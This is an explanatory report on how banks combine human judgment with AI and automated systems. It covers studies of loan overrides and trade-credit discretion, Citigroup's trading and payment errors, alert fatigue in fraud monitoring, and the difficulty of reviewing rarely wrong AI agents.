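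A yes-or-no signal also makes overrides harder to interpret. Refusing an applicant with a score of 52% is an ordinary difference of opinion, but refusing one with a score of 97% suggests that the officer has learned something important or that the model has made a serious mistake, and either is worth investigating. The two refusals look the same in a log of yes-or-no signals. An auditor also cannot use such a log to check whether about 80% of applicants with scores near 80% repay, or to discover that one group of customers repeatedly scores just below the threshold.

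A bank can recover much of this by storing the score behind every signal and showing it to the people who validate the model. But they can't fully replace the loan officer, who is often the only employee to have spoken to the applicant and is therefore the most likely to recognize an absurd score.

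## Giving staff the final say at a German savings bank and among trade lenders

At one of Germany's largest savings banks, bankers saw the AI's estimate of a loan's risk, but not its decision on whether to invest, and they had the final say on the advice that went to customers. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) compared this advice with the AI's own and then tested how customers responded to it.

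### What the bankers changed

The bank was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. In September 2021, 27 experienced bankers from two branches each assessed ten loans from a set of 24 old loans from an online lending platform. They had the same seven facts as the AI, including the interest rate and the borrower's income and occupation. Each banker put the loan in one of seven risk classes and recommended whether to invest, then saw the AI's risk class and answered again. The researchers checked one recommendation from each round and paid ten euros for each correct one.

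The bankers' recommendations matched the AI's about 59% of the time before they saw its risk class and 70% of the time afterwards. In an earlier test, the AI had been right on 73% of loans. On the loans the bankers assessed, their final advice was right 3 percentage points less often than the AI's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the bankers did not compromise the quality of the advice. But the study included so few bankers that the result is consistent with anything from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 2. A loss of 3 points would mean that the bankers were right in about 45% of disagreements, and overrides raise accuracy only if more than half are right.

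The direction of the changes is known only for the ten loans that customers later saw. For each of these, the researchers used the bankers' most common answer, which was the same as the AI's on four loans. The table shows the other six.

| Borrower and purpose | AI | Bankers with AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed, business | Very high risk, don't invest | High risk, don't invest | Repaid |
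| Engineer, combining debts | Low risk, invest | Moderate risk, invest | Repaid |
| Care worker, card debt | Low risk, invest | High risk, invest | Defaulted |
| Care worker, renovation | Moderate risk, invest | High risk, don't invest | Repaid |
| Engineer, renovation | High risk, don't invest | Moderate risk, invest | Repaid |
| Team leader, card debt | Very low risk, invest | High risk, invest | Repaid |

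The bankers raised the risk class on four loans and lowered it on two. They reversed two recommendations, one rightly and one wrongly, so the advice was right on seven loans out of ten with or without their changes.

The bankers' advice on the two card-debt loans is odd because "high risk" on the AI's scale means a 60–80% chance of default, but these loans were worth making only if that chance was below about 25%. The bankers earned money for correct recommendations but not for correct risk classes, so they may have taken less care over the classes.

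### How customers responded

That autumn, research assistants recruited 137 customers visiting the two branches, and the analysis included 130 of them. Each customer had 100 euros to invest or keep for each of the ten loans, and decided before and again after receiving advice. A few won the real proceeds of one of their decisions.

The researchers told some customers that the advice came from an AI, some that it came from a banker who had worked with an AI, and the rest that it came from a banker. The last two groups received identical advice, but the third group wasn't told that an AI had helped produce it. The experiment therefore can't show how customers respond to advice that a person produced alone.

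On the four loans where the AI and the bankers gave the same advice, customers followed it 79% of the time when it came from a banker with AI and 68% of the time when it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, after adjustment for differences in the advice and the customers, the gap was 15.5 percentage points. It was 21.3 points on the riskier loans and 9.4 points on the safer ones, where it was not statistically significant. Hiding the AI's involvement made no significant difference.

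Some of the gap may come from how the banker and the AI were described. Customers who heard from a banker also read that the banker's commission gave no incentive to mislead them, while those who heard from the AI read about neural networks and the share of defaults it had caught.

Yang and colleagues also report that customers earned 45% more when a banker was involved. This figure is misleading because it comes from a logarithmic scale, which gives enormous weight to losing everything. Avoiding a total loss on 8 more decisions in every 100 would be enough to produce the 45% figure, but would be worth only about 8 euros per decision.

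The advice probably didn't make customers any money. Their first choices would have paid an average of 115 euros per loan, compared with 111 for their choices after advice. By the experiment's payoff formula, following the bankers on every loan would also have paid 111 euros, and following the AI 107. Both had advised against lending to the self-employed borrower, whose loan turned 100 euros into 231. Ten loans are too few to judge either adviser, but they show that advice can be right 70% of the time and still reduce customers' returns.

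### Why a banker's name persuades

To find out why people followed the banker more, the researchers ran an online experiment in 2024 and analysed answers from 87 German speakers. Everyone saw the same ten loans with the bankers' version of the advice and read that it was right about 70% of the time, but the named source differed. People followed the advice 7.1 percentage points more often when they thought a banker had worked with the AI, about half the gap in the branches.

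Beforehand, participants guessed that a banker would be right 65% of the time, an AI 69% and a banker with an AI 76%. These guesses did not explain who followed the advice. *Emotional trust*, meaning how comfortable people felt relying on the adviser, seemed to matter instead. Participants who were unsure of their own first choices felt more comfortable when a banker was involved, and people who felt comfortable followed the advice more. This accounted for an increase of about 4 points in how much unsure participants followed the advice, but had no detectable effect among confident ones.

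This explanation is plausible but not established. Participants rated their trust after deciding, so some may have reported feeling comfortable because they had already followed the advice. On average, the banker's involvement also raised ratings of the adviser's expertise about as much as ratings of comfort, and neither increase was significant. The study therefore can't rule out that some people thought the banker knew more.

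Whatever the cause, a banker's name can make customers more likely to follow both good and bad advice. If 30 of 100 recommendations were wrong and customers couldn't tell which, then at the rates for the four identical loans they would follow about 48 right and 20 wrong recommendations from the AI, and about 55 right and 24 wrong ones from a banker with AI. Following more of the advice helps customers only if it is better than their own judgment.

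HEC Paris, the business school where Yang works, quotes her as saying that a human in the loop "can be a strategic advantage". But a bank gets this advantage whether or not the human checks anything. Customers who see a banker's name can't tell whether the banker studied the loan or passed on the AI's output unread. If the banker didn't read it, the name makes customers less likely to question advice that nobody checked. The effect was strongest on riskier loans, where customers most need to be careful.

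### A slider for trade lenders

An older experiment gave staff the more limited power to adjust the machine's figure. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) studied 428 companies that offer trade credit, meaning they sell goods to other businesses and let them pay later. These suppliers, which are not banks and charge no interest, subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose neural network scored each customer from 0 to 100 and recommended a credit limit.

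In late November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the lenders got a slider on their screens. It started at the recommended limit, and staff could drag it left towards "Conservative" or right towards "Aggressive". An email and a webinar encouraged them to use it when they had information about a customer that the model lacked. The other half saw the recommended limit as before, and neither half knew it was in an experiment.

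Among lenders with the slider, the average gap between what they lent and what the model recommended widened by about 18 percentage points more than in the control group. Their total lending did not change, because their many small cuts offset a smaller number of large increases.

Over the next two months, the lenders with the slider had fewer late payments, and their customers' credit scores at Experian, a separate credit bureau, improved. The table shows the changes relative to the control group.

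| Customers | Share of credit paid late (percentage points) | Experian score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All | −13.0 | +2.8 |
| Private firms without social media accounts | −17.8 | +3.9 |
| Private firms with social media accounts | −4.5 (not significant) | +1.0 (not significant) |
| Companies listed on a stock exchange | −1.3 (not significant) | +0.4 (not significant) |
| Firms with many competing suppliers | +24.9 (weak evidence) | −0.8 (not significant) |

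Discretion helped with small firms that have little public information, where a supplier may well have information the model lacks. Lenders' notes on customers include remarks such as "Heard rumor that they lost their largest customer." Lenders had written a comment about 18% of the customers on whom they departed most from the model, compared with 6% of the rest.

Discretion seems to have made late payment worse among firms that several suppliers were competing for. Costello and colleagues suggest that lenders knowingly took more risk to win business, and report a 68% larger rise in orders among lenders with the slider. That estimate is very imprecise, and a rise of that size is hard to reconcile with the fact that total lending stayed the same.

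### Permission or a reminder?

Sutherland, in *Technology is changing lending*, doubts that the slider gave lenders much authority they did not already have. Before the experiment, the credit they extended already differed from the recommendation by more than 50% on average, and the control group could still depart from it. The slider may mainly have reminded lenders that they could disagree.

Sutherland also points out that lenders changed the limits of newer customers nearly three times as much as those of long-standing ones. The opposite would be more likely if lenders were using soft information built up over years of dealing with a customer. Costello and colleagues had already offered another explanation, which is that lenders investigate new customers closely, while the model has little payment history to learn from. Both explanations fit the data. If Sutherland is right, a bank might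 get some of the same benefit by prompting staff to consider what the model is missing, without changing anyone's powers.

The experiment also had the slider in place for only three months, and its model dates from 2018. That model already did about as well as the lenders on private firms with social media accounts, and a current model that can read more kinds of information would probably leave less for staff to add.

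Later research fills some of the gaps. Jansen and colleagues' car-loan experiment compared people with a machine that decided alone, and Chen and colleagues could link how much officers added to profit with the reasons they had written down.

### What a bank can measure

When staff have the full final say, a bank can record how often they agree with the AI and, for loans it makes, who was right when they disagreed. But staff would sometimes agree with the AI even without its advice. At the savings bank, staff agreed with the AI 59% of the time before seeing its risk class and 70% of the time afterwards. Yang and colleagues could measure this difference only because they had asked staff for a judgment beforehand. A bank could ask its staff for one on a sample of files.

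Adjustments to a score are more informative because they show how far an officer disagrees with the model, even when the decision stays the same. Suppose a model gives an applicant a 70% chance of repaying and an officer raises it to 80%. A standard measure of error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting repayment as 1 and default as 0.

| Outcome | Error of the model's 70% | Error of the officer's 80% |
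|---|---|---|
| Borrower repays | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Borrower defaults | 0.49 | 0.64 |

The officer's change reduces the average error if more than 75% of such borrowers repay. The bank would have approved many of these loans at 70% anyway, so a record of yes-or-no decisions would show no override to evaluate.

The trade lenders' slider could not support this calculation because it changed a credit limit, not a probability, and a higher limit can itself make a debt harder to repay. Credit2B also did not record how lenders moved the slider, so Costello and colleagues had to infer this from the amounts lent. Moving the slider changed the credit report that many lenders filed to justify a loan, so a later reader could mistake the lender's limit for the model's. A bank that lets staff adjust a score should therefore store the original score, the adjusted score and the reason for the change.

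## Ignored warnings at Citigroup and in fraud checks

The savings bankers and trade lenders considered one recommendation at a time. Staff who handle trades, payments and fraud alerts can face hundreds of warnings, most of them false alarms, and may learn to dismiss them without reading them. One of the best-documented cases of ignored warnings in banking did not involve AI. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm meant to sell $58 million of shares, but dismissed a window containing 711 warnings and sent $196 billion of sell orders to the firm's trading system.

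Two UK regulators later fined the firm: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees the soundness of banks and large investment firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe the morning almost minute by minute.

### 58 million in the wrong field

The trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares to hedge a client's trade. The order screen had one field for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion.

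The trader then checked the total in a field that multiplied the units by the index price. But the price feed was down and the system had substituted a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected number. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

At 8:56 the warning window opened, with 18 of its 711 lines visible. According to the PRA, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which cancel an order and which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft warnings. Given the options "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", the trader chose to override without scrolling down. The only soft warning about the size of the whole basket was at the bottom of the list, and because of the missing price it showed only that the system could not find the total. A second window then showed the value of the remaining orders, about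 $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the basket | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks cancelled | 58 | $248bn |
| The trading system refused, because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
| The selling algorithm received | 284 | $189bn |
| Automatic controls suspended during the selling | 242 | $163bn |
| Remained available for sale | 42 | $24.6bn |

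The algorithm was designed to sell in small portions over the day. Within five minutes of its start, an index of European shares was down just over 4%. At 9:07 the trader opened a separate risk system to check a junior colleague's booking, saw a large and growing short position, and realized something was wrong. By the time the trader canceled the order at 9:10, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares.

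The firm lost $48 million on the trade. The FCA fined it £27,766,200, and the PRA fined it £33,880,000 for weaknesses in its trading controls going back to 2018. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013. Such a block would have stopped the entire order. The London firm added its own 11 days after the error.

### Why the case matters for AI alerts

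Fixed rules produced all these warnings. One rule triggered a soft warning whenever an order for a single stock exceeded $50 million. No model had estimated how likely the order was to be a mistake.

Whether people read a warning probably depends on how often such warnings have mattered and how easy they are to dismiss. Warnings from an AI can be just as frequent and as easy to dismiss. In November 2020, a trader on the Citigroup desk closed the warning window on an order that then went wrong. The trader explained that the warning appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. An internal audit of other equity desks that year found that nobody monitored whether traders were right to override soft warnings in the same order system.

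Within a few minutes, the trader in the 2022 case accepted a wrong automated figure and overrode hundreds of correct warnings. Accepting the figure resembles automation bias, but overriding the warnings isn't evidence of distrust, because the trader hadn't read them.

Hard blocks worked better than warnings here because no legitimate order on that desk was likely to be worth $444 billion. Fraud checks rarely have such a clear threshold. A transfer of 9,000 euros to a new payee may be a theft or a deposit on a new kitchen, so a bank that blocked every such transfer would stop many honest customers from making legitimate payments.

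### A second pair of eyes

Banks often rely on a second employee to catch errors the first one misses. In April 2024, Citigroup credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, and two employees missed the error, according to a Financial Times account carried by the Irish Times (*Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280*, 2025).

A sanctions filter wrongly stopped four payments totalling $280 to an account in Brazil. Citigroup quickly cleared them, but they remained stuck in the system, and its technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, and the employee failed to delete them. A second official, whose job was to check the transaction, also missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes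 after the payment posted.

No money left the bank. Citigroup told Fortune that a payment of that size "could not actually have been executed" (Lake, 2025, *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*). Even so, the bank had ten near misses of $1 billion or more that year, down from 13 the year before.

Neither account explains why the second official missed the error, but an invented example illustrates how little a second checker can add. In it, 100 payments contain a mistake.

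| Arrangement | First checker misses | Second checker misses, of those | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| One careful checker | 10% | – | 10 |
| Two careful checkers, working independently | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| The second assumes that the first was careful | 10% | 60% | 6 |
| Each counts on the other | 20% | 60% | 12 |

In the last row, two checkers do worse than one careful checker. Even conscientious checkers may not be independent, because a confusing screen can mislead both of them. In both Citigroup cases, the person who found the mistake was looking at a different figure elsewhere in the bank's systems. The trader saw the desk's risk position, and the third payments employee saw the account balances. A second checker is likely to catch more errors by comparing the payment with the customer's original instruction than by rereading the screen where a colleague typed it.

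The same applies when the first checker is an AI. An analyst who sees the AI's verdict before opening the file is no longer an independent check. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) re-examines experiments on tasks such as spotting deceptive reviews and finds that combining separate judgments from a person and an AI gives more accurate answers than showing the person the AI's advice. For a bank, this would mean having the analyst record a view before seeing the AI's verdict, at least in cases where a mistake would be most expensive.

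### How an accurate system produces mostly false alarms

*Alert fatigue* is the tendency to pay less attention to alerts after seeing too many, especially when most are false. Fraud and money-laundering teams are prone to it because few of the transactions they monitor are criminal.

Suppose a bank processes 1,000,000 transactions, of which 1,000 are illicit. Its system correctly flags 90% of the illicit transactions (900) and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones (9,990). Analysts therefore receive 10,890 alerts, and only about 8% of them involve illicit transactions.

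People who hear that a system catches 90% of crimes and wrongly flags only 1% of honest customers tend to expect most of its alerts to be real. This error, the *base-rate fallacy*, comes from neglecting how rare crime is. The table shows how the queue would change with a better system.

| Illicit transactions caught | Legitimate transactions flagged | Real alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
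|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 100% | 1% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 90% | 0.7% | 900 | 6,993 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |

Catching every crime would barely change what analysts see. The review *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) describes a study in which replacing traditional rules with AI cut false alarms by 30%. The third row applies that cut to this example, and 89% of alerts would still be false.

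Real queues are often about this bad. According to figures published by Swift, the payment-messaging network, roughly 70–95% of money-laundering alerts are false alarms and 2–10% lead to a report to the authorities, though such data are difficult to collect. The proportion of false alarms can be much higher in cybersecurity. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large operation where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

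Hong Kong's banking supervisor, the HKMA (2024), sees machine learning as a possible way to reduce excessive false alarms, but spending on AI does not guarantee fewer of them. *Banks boost AI surveillance but operational gaps stay* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a survey in which more than 90% of institutions still had alert-heavy surveillance. False alarms remained the biggest problem, with no meaningful improvement since 2024. A company that sells monitoring of staff communications commissioned the survey, so it had some interest in finding a problem.

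### How dismissing alerts becomes a habit

An analyst who spends 20 minutes on each alert and has six productive hours a day can check 18 alerts. If 8% of alerts are real, she would see no real case on about one working day in five, and she would be right 92% of the time if she closed every alert unread.

She also gets very little feedback on the other 8%. Unlike the victim of a card theft, a money launderer whose alert she wrongly closes won't complain. Escalating a false alarm takes up her time and may irritate a colleague. Each dismissal saves her 20 minutes and almost never has visible consequences, so dismissing alerts easily becomes a habit. But if everyone closes alerts this way, the bank will miss all 900 real cases.

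This is different from distrust of AI. In Dietvorst and colleagues' study, participants turned to a human forecast after seeing a model err. A tired analyst may have no objection to the model and no forecast of her own to use instead. She would probably treat a human colleague's referrals the same way if 92% of them led nowhere. Distrust might even lead her to work harder, investigating from scratch instead of accepting the software's summary.

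Fatigue and distrust can be hard to separate in practice, because every false alarm is a visible error by the system and so can cause distrust. A bank could try giving analysts a short queue of alerts that the same model rates as very likely to be real. If they start investigating properly, fatigue was probably the problem. If they still dismiss the alerts, they may distrust the model, and showing them how its past alerts turned out might help. That evidence would do little for fatigue, since most of the alerts really are false.

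### Ranking the queue

When there are more alerts than analysts can read, some go unread whatever the bank's policy is. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) describes a hypothetical mobile-money service where fixed rules would raise about 533,000 alerts a day. No team could read that many, so analysts would have to choose arbitrarily which to read. A machine-learning model set to flag only the most suspicious cases would raise about 255 a day, enough work for 12 to 14 people. It would miss most of the laundering, but it would make better use of the analysts' time than choosing alerts arbitrarily.

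OCBC, a bank in Singapore, has tried this on *money mules*, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, of which analysts can investigate about 100. A language model then writes a short explanation of each alert.

| Alerts at OCBC | Fixed rules | AI ranking |
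|---|---|---|
| Alerts per month | 211 | 302 |
| Share that analysts confirmed as mules | 61% | 89% |
| Confirmed mules per month (calculated) | about 129 | about 269 |
| False alarms per month (calculated) | about 82 | about 33 |

This is a large improvement in a working bank, although it covers only a month of use and has no randomized comparison. The 89% measures how often analysts agreed with the model, and they saw its explanation of why the customer looked suspicious before deciding, so some of the increase could be automation bias. Having analysts judge a sample of cases without the score or the explanation would help to settle this. The explanations from all three language models that OCBC tested also sometimes exaggerated how much a factor had contributed to the score, occasionally by ten times.

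A queue where nine in ten alerts are real should cause much less fatigue, but it may encourage complacency. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders are starting to worry about complacency.

### What analysts do with a wrong "harmless"

The most informative experiment on AI triage involved cybersecurity analysts, not bank staff. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), Bono, who works for Microsoft, tested one of the company's products on 167 professionals. Each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as possible phishing. One group worked without AI. Another saw the AI's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it classified as malicious at the front of the queue. A third got the emails in the same order but did not know that an AI had chosen it.

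Unaided analysts caught just 79% of the malicious emails, and only 42% of the emails they called malicious really were. Bono planted some wrong verdicts to see how people respond to AI mistakes.

| AI verdict | What the table measures | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | Analysts who agreed | 82% | 88% |
| Malicious, wrong | Analysts who made the same mistake | 48% | 54% |
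| Harmless, correct | Analysts who agreed | 65% | 86% |
| Harmless, wrong | Analysts who missed the threat | 17% | 46% |

Only the differences in the last two rows were statistically significant. Analysts kept investigating when the AI called an email malicious, but a false "harmless" verdict made them nearly three times as likely to miss a threat. They had reason to follow "harmless" verdicts, since Bono had told them that 95% of them were correct.

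Bono concludes that analysts shouldn't spend time on emails the AI considers harmless, because they would mostly agree with it anyway. Microsoft's product already closes these emails automatically. In the experiment, skipping them would have let analysts find 6.5 times as many threats per minute if the AI made no mistakes, and about 5 times as many if it caught 80% of threats and 80% of its "malicious" verdicts were right. Most of the gain came from having fewer harmless emails to read, so with that lower accuracy, the figure fell to 3.1 if 20% of the emails were malicious instead of about 12%.

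Bono's figures make it less clear that this is safe. Suppose 500 emails include 100 threats, and the AI has the lower accuracy. It sends 80 of the threats to the analysts, who confirm about 70, and closes the other 20. Unaided analysts would have found 79. After adjustment for experience, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant. If analysts with the AI also read the emails it would have closed, they would catch 54% of those 20 threats, about 11 more, for a total of 81. But they would have to read 400 more emails and would wrongly flag about 53 of them. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of a missed threat, which in a bank could be a customer's savings.

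### Letting software close alerts

The best argument for automatic closure is that, realistically, tired analysts would otherwise review every alert. Suppose analysts working through 10,890 alerts catch 70% of the 900 real ones, or 630. If an AI first closes 80% of the false alarms and mistakenly closes 5% of the real cases, 2,853 alerts remain, of which 855 are real. Analysts then need to catch only about 74% of those 855 to match their earlier result, and with about a quarter as many alerts to review, they might well do much better.

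People are also an imperfect standard for judging software. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) reports that human advisers suppressed warnings about high-risk investments in 16–26% of cases, while AI models almost never did. But advising investors is a different job from investigating bank accounts. In *Can AI spot AML red flags?*, Randall (2026) reports that the best of 14 AI models tested on money-laundering investigations passed only 43%. This result is a reason not to hand the whole job to AI yet, although a failed investigation doesn't necessarily mean that an alert was wrongly closed.

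Banks can save time without letting the software decide. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says that AI agents halve the time it takes to research an alert (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). In the Netherlands, analysts still decide whether to report a customer, according to *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring* (2026), a paper by the Dutch banking association (NVB). The work is also less urgent than checking card payments. *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026) mentions a 60-day window for filing a suspicious activity report. It also warns that aggressive automation without human validation can increase a bank's risk of fines.

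The main danger of closing alerts automatically is that nobody sees the mistakes, and rechecking a small sample can easily miss them. In the example, the AI closes 8,037 alerts, and 45 of them are real, about one in 180. If the bank rechecked a random sample of 100 closed alerts, it would have a 57% chance of finding no mistakes. With a sample of 500, the chance would still be about 6%.

OCBC has a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues estimate that about one in five real mules score below the alert threshold, but they calculated this from reviewed cases, so nobody knows how many mules are among the thousands of accounts that no analyst opened. The bank also retrains the model on its analysts' decisions, so a new kind of mule that scores low may never enter the training data.

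During Citigroup's 2022 error, the firm's systems generated 234 alerts about suspended orders while the algorithm was selling, but a badly set filter in one monitoring team's software removed 226 of them. The team raised the matter by email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. A second team, covering for colleagues on leave, received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not escalate them. Its members were busy calling trading desks and reading the news to find out why the market was falling.

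Temporary changes to thresholds can also stay in place too long. One Citigroup control suspended trading in a stock whose price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020, staff raised the limit from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the error two years later. At 5%, the control would have suspended more of the mistaken orders.

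A more cautious approach is to automate only the simplest alerts. Treliant, a consultancy, describes an American bank's proposal to automate the investigation of alerts about *structuring* (splitting cash deposits or withdrawals to avoid reporting rules) when there was no other suspicious activity. Staff would still investigate cases that involved wire transfers, customers the bank had reported before, or customers under police inquiry, and they would review a sample of the automated cases. People would therefore still handle the cases where wrongly closing an alert would probably do the most harm, but the sample would have to be large to reveal rare mistakes in the automated ones.

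## Checking the work of AI agents that are rarely wrong

An analyst reviewing a fraud alert makes one judgment about one transaction. Banks now also use AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with many steps on their own and produce finished work. The person who receives that work has to check all of it for errors, although it usually contains none.

### From deciding a case to approving a document

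First Internet Bank of Indiana uses agents to research applicants for government-backed small-business loans. Compliance reviews that took eight to ten hours now take less than one, according to PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026). The bank estimates that agents free 24,300 staff hours a year across four kinds of compliance work. Bretton AI, which sells the agents, says they do the research before an analyst opens the file and leave the decision to the analyst.

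At DBS in Singapore, agents draft credit memos, in which bankers request approval for a loan, and bankers refine them with what they know about the client. Memos and related work take up to 40% of a relationship manager's time, and the bank wants to cut this by at least 30%, according to finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers*. TD's first agent gathers missing documents and verifies data for mortgage applications, which saves 15 hours, according to Crosman's (2026) *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions*.

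BNY, a New York bank that holds and moves money for institutions, had 134 "digital employees" and about 48,100 human ones in February, according to InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026). Microsoft's *The making of a frontier firm*, an account by one of BNY's suppliers, describes an agent that repairs payment addresses, for example by working out whether "York" is in Britain or South Africa. A second agent drafts replies to clients who ask why a transfer hasn't settled. People review the output of both. Other agents do reconciliation, matching the bank's records against each other. Goldman Sachs has built agents that do trade accounting and check new clients' documents, and people review their work too, according to American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding*.

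A loan officer who gets a risk score still has to read the file to form her own view, but when an agent writes the memo, it chooses which facts she reads. Suppose the memo on the bakery loan leaves out the tax office's letter about the unpaid debt. Every sentence in the memo could be true, and she couldn't tell from it that the recommendation is wrong. To find the omission, she would have to go back to the original documents, which is much of the work the agent was supposed to save.

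Reviewers also reject good work. At BNY, they sent back some of the payment agent's correct output because they were used to the old way of doing things. Microsoft describes the remedy as "coaching, recalibration, retraining", which is reasonable if somebody has confirmed that the returned work was correct. Otherwise, a bank that discourages reviewers from sending work back may also discourage them from looking for mistakes.

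### Why people miss rare errors

Attention declines when people watch for something that seldom happens. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second.

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they are not tired. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures, as a simplified version of baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely found anything gave up each search sooner.

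Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped test images into the ordinary workload of a breast-screening practice, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in these images, but only 12% when they read the same images in a session where half showed cancer.

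Bank reviewers work under similar conditions, but these percentages don't carry over to them because checking a memo against a tax return differs from looking for a tumour. If a reviewer approves 20 memos a day and one in 200 contains a serious error, she will encounter an error about once every two working weeks. If the agent improves to one error in 2,000, she will encounter one about every five months. She usually won't learn about the errors she missed, so the agent will seem more accurate to her than it is.

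### Polished output looks correct

Experienced staff check documents quickly by recognizing patterns. Leigh Coney, a consultant whom Crosman quotes in her article on bored reviewers, argues that this habit works against them when they check AI drafts, because they see the right structure and a professional tone and don't look closer. Sloppy writing by a person is often a sign of sloppy research, but a language model can write just as well when it has misread a figure.

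In experiments for *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked people how likely a model's answers were to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, although those answers were no more accurate.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked on a business problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. Without AI, 84% reached the correct answer, compared with 70% of those who used GPT-4 and 60% of those who used GPT-4 after a short training session on it. Graders still gave higher ratings to the written recommendations of the consultants who used AI, so a manager who judged those documents by their quality would have preferred the group that was wrong more often.

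Training in AI may not protect reviewers much. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included evaluating its output critically. Doctors who got sound advice from the model on all six cases scored 85%, and those who got advice with planted errors in three of the six scored 73%. Part of that gap comes from losing good advice on three cases, and the study had no group working without AI to show how much. The doctors given flawed advice also saw errors in half their cases, while a bank's reviewer may go weeks without seeing one.

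### What bankers report

In Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), a survey of 230 US bank professionals, 34% named automation bias as the human factor that poses the greatest risk to their AI safety framework. Another 27% chose badly aligned incentives, 21% a lack of skills, and 17% AI tools that staff use without permission. Wolters Kluwer sells compliance software and services to banks, so it benefits if banks worry about these risks.

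The survey also measures opinion, not how often reviewers defer to AI. Respondents had to pick one of four answers, and only about 16 more people chose automation bias than incentives, a gap that could easily be chance. The two answers also overlap. Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer told Crosman that people whose employer rewards them for speed will probably defer to the AI and say its work looks good.

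American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* is easy to misread, because its headline is based on a question about where banks were *least prepared* for an AI incident. The 34% who chose kill switches, which shut a model down, may work at banks that have one but have never tested it.

The FT Longitude survey of banking executives, which the vendors SAS and Microsoft sponsored, suggests that reviewers will soon have more agents to check. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 41% of respondents said their bank already used agents, and 76% expected AI to make risk and credit decisions autonomously and at scale by 2031.

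### What a proper check costs

Suppose an agent saves four hours of preparation on each loan file, and checking its work properly takes three hours. The bank then saves one hour per file. If a reviewer skims each file for half an hour instead, the bank saves three and a half hours, and she finishes six times as many files as a careful colleague. Since most files contain no errors, her manager will notice the extra speed long before any harm.

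Checking can even take more time than the agent saves. Patrick Hall of George Washington University gave Crosman the example of an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes, which a person then takes 11 hours to verify. He sees commercial pressure to report the three minutes and leave out the 11 hours. He also expects banks to be tempted to remove the reviewers, because paying for both agents and people is expensive.

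Ordinary plans for growth can put pressure on human review. Goldman's technology chief, Marco Argenti, told American Banker that with AI the same group of people can handle five to ten times as many cases. If they work the same hours, each case will get between a tenth and a fifth of the human attention it had before.

Checking takes so long because the reviewer doesn't know where the error is. Chris Churchman, who runs Goldman's Marquee platform for clients, says that if 90% of an AI's facts are right, users still have to check every one, according to 华尔街见闻's *高盛的“AI实战*, a Chinese report on a podcast interview. Higher accuracy doesn't remove the problem. If a memo contains 50 facts, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, about 40% of memos will contain at least one mistake. At 99.9%, about one in 20 will.

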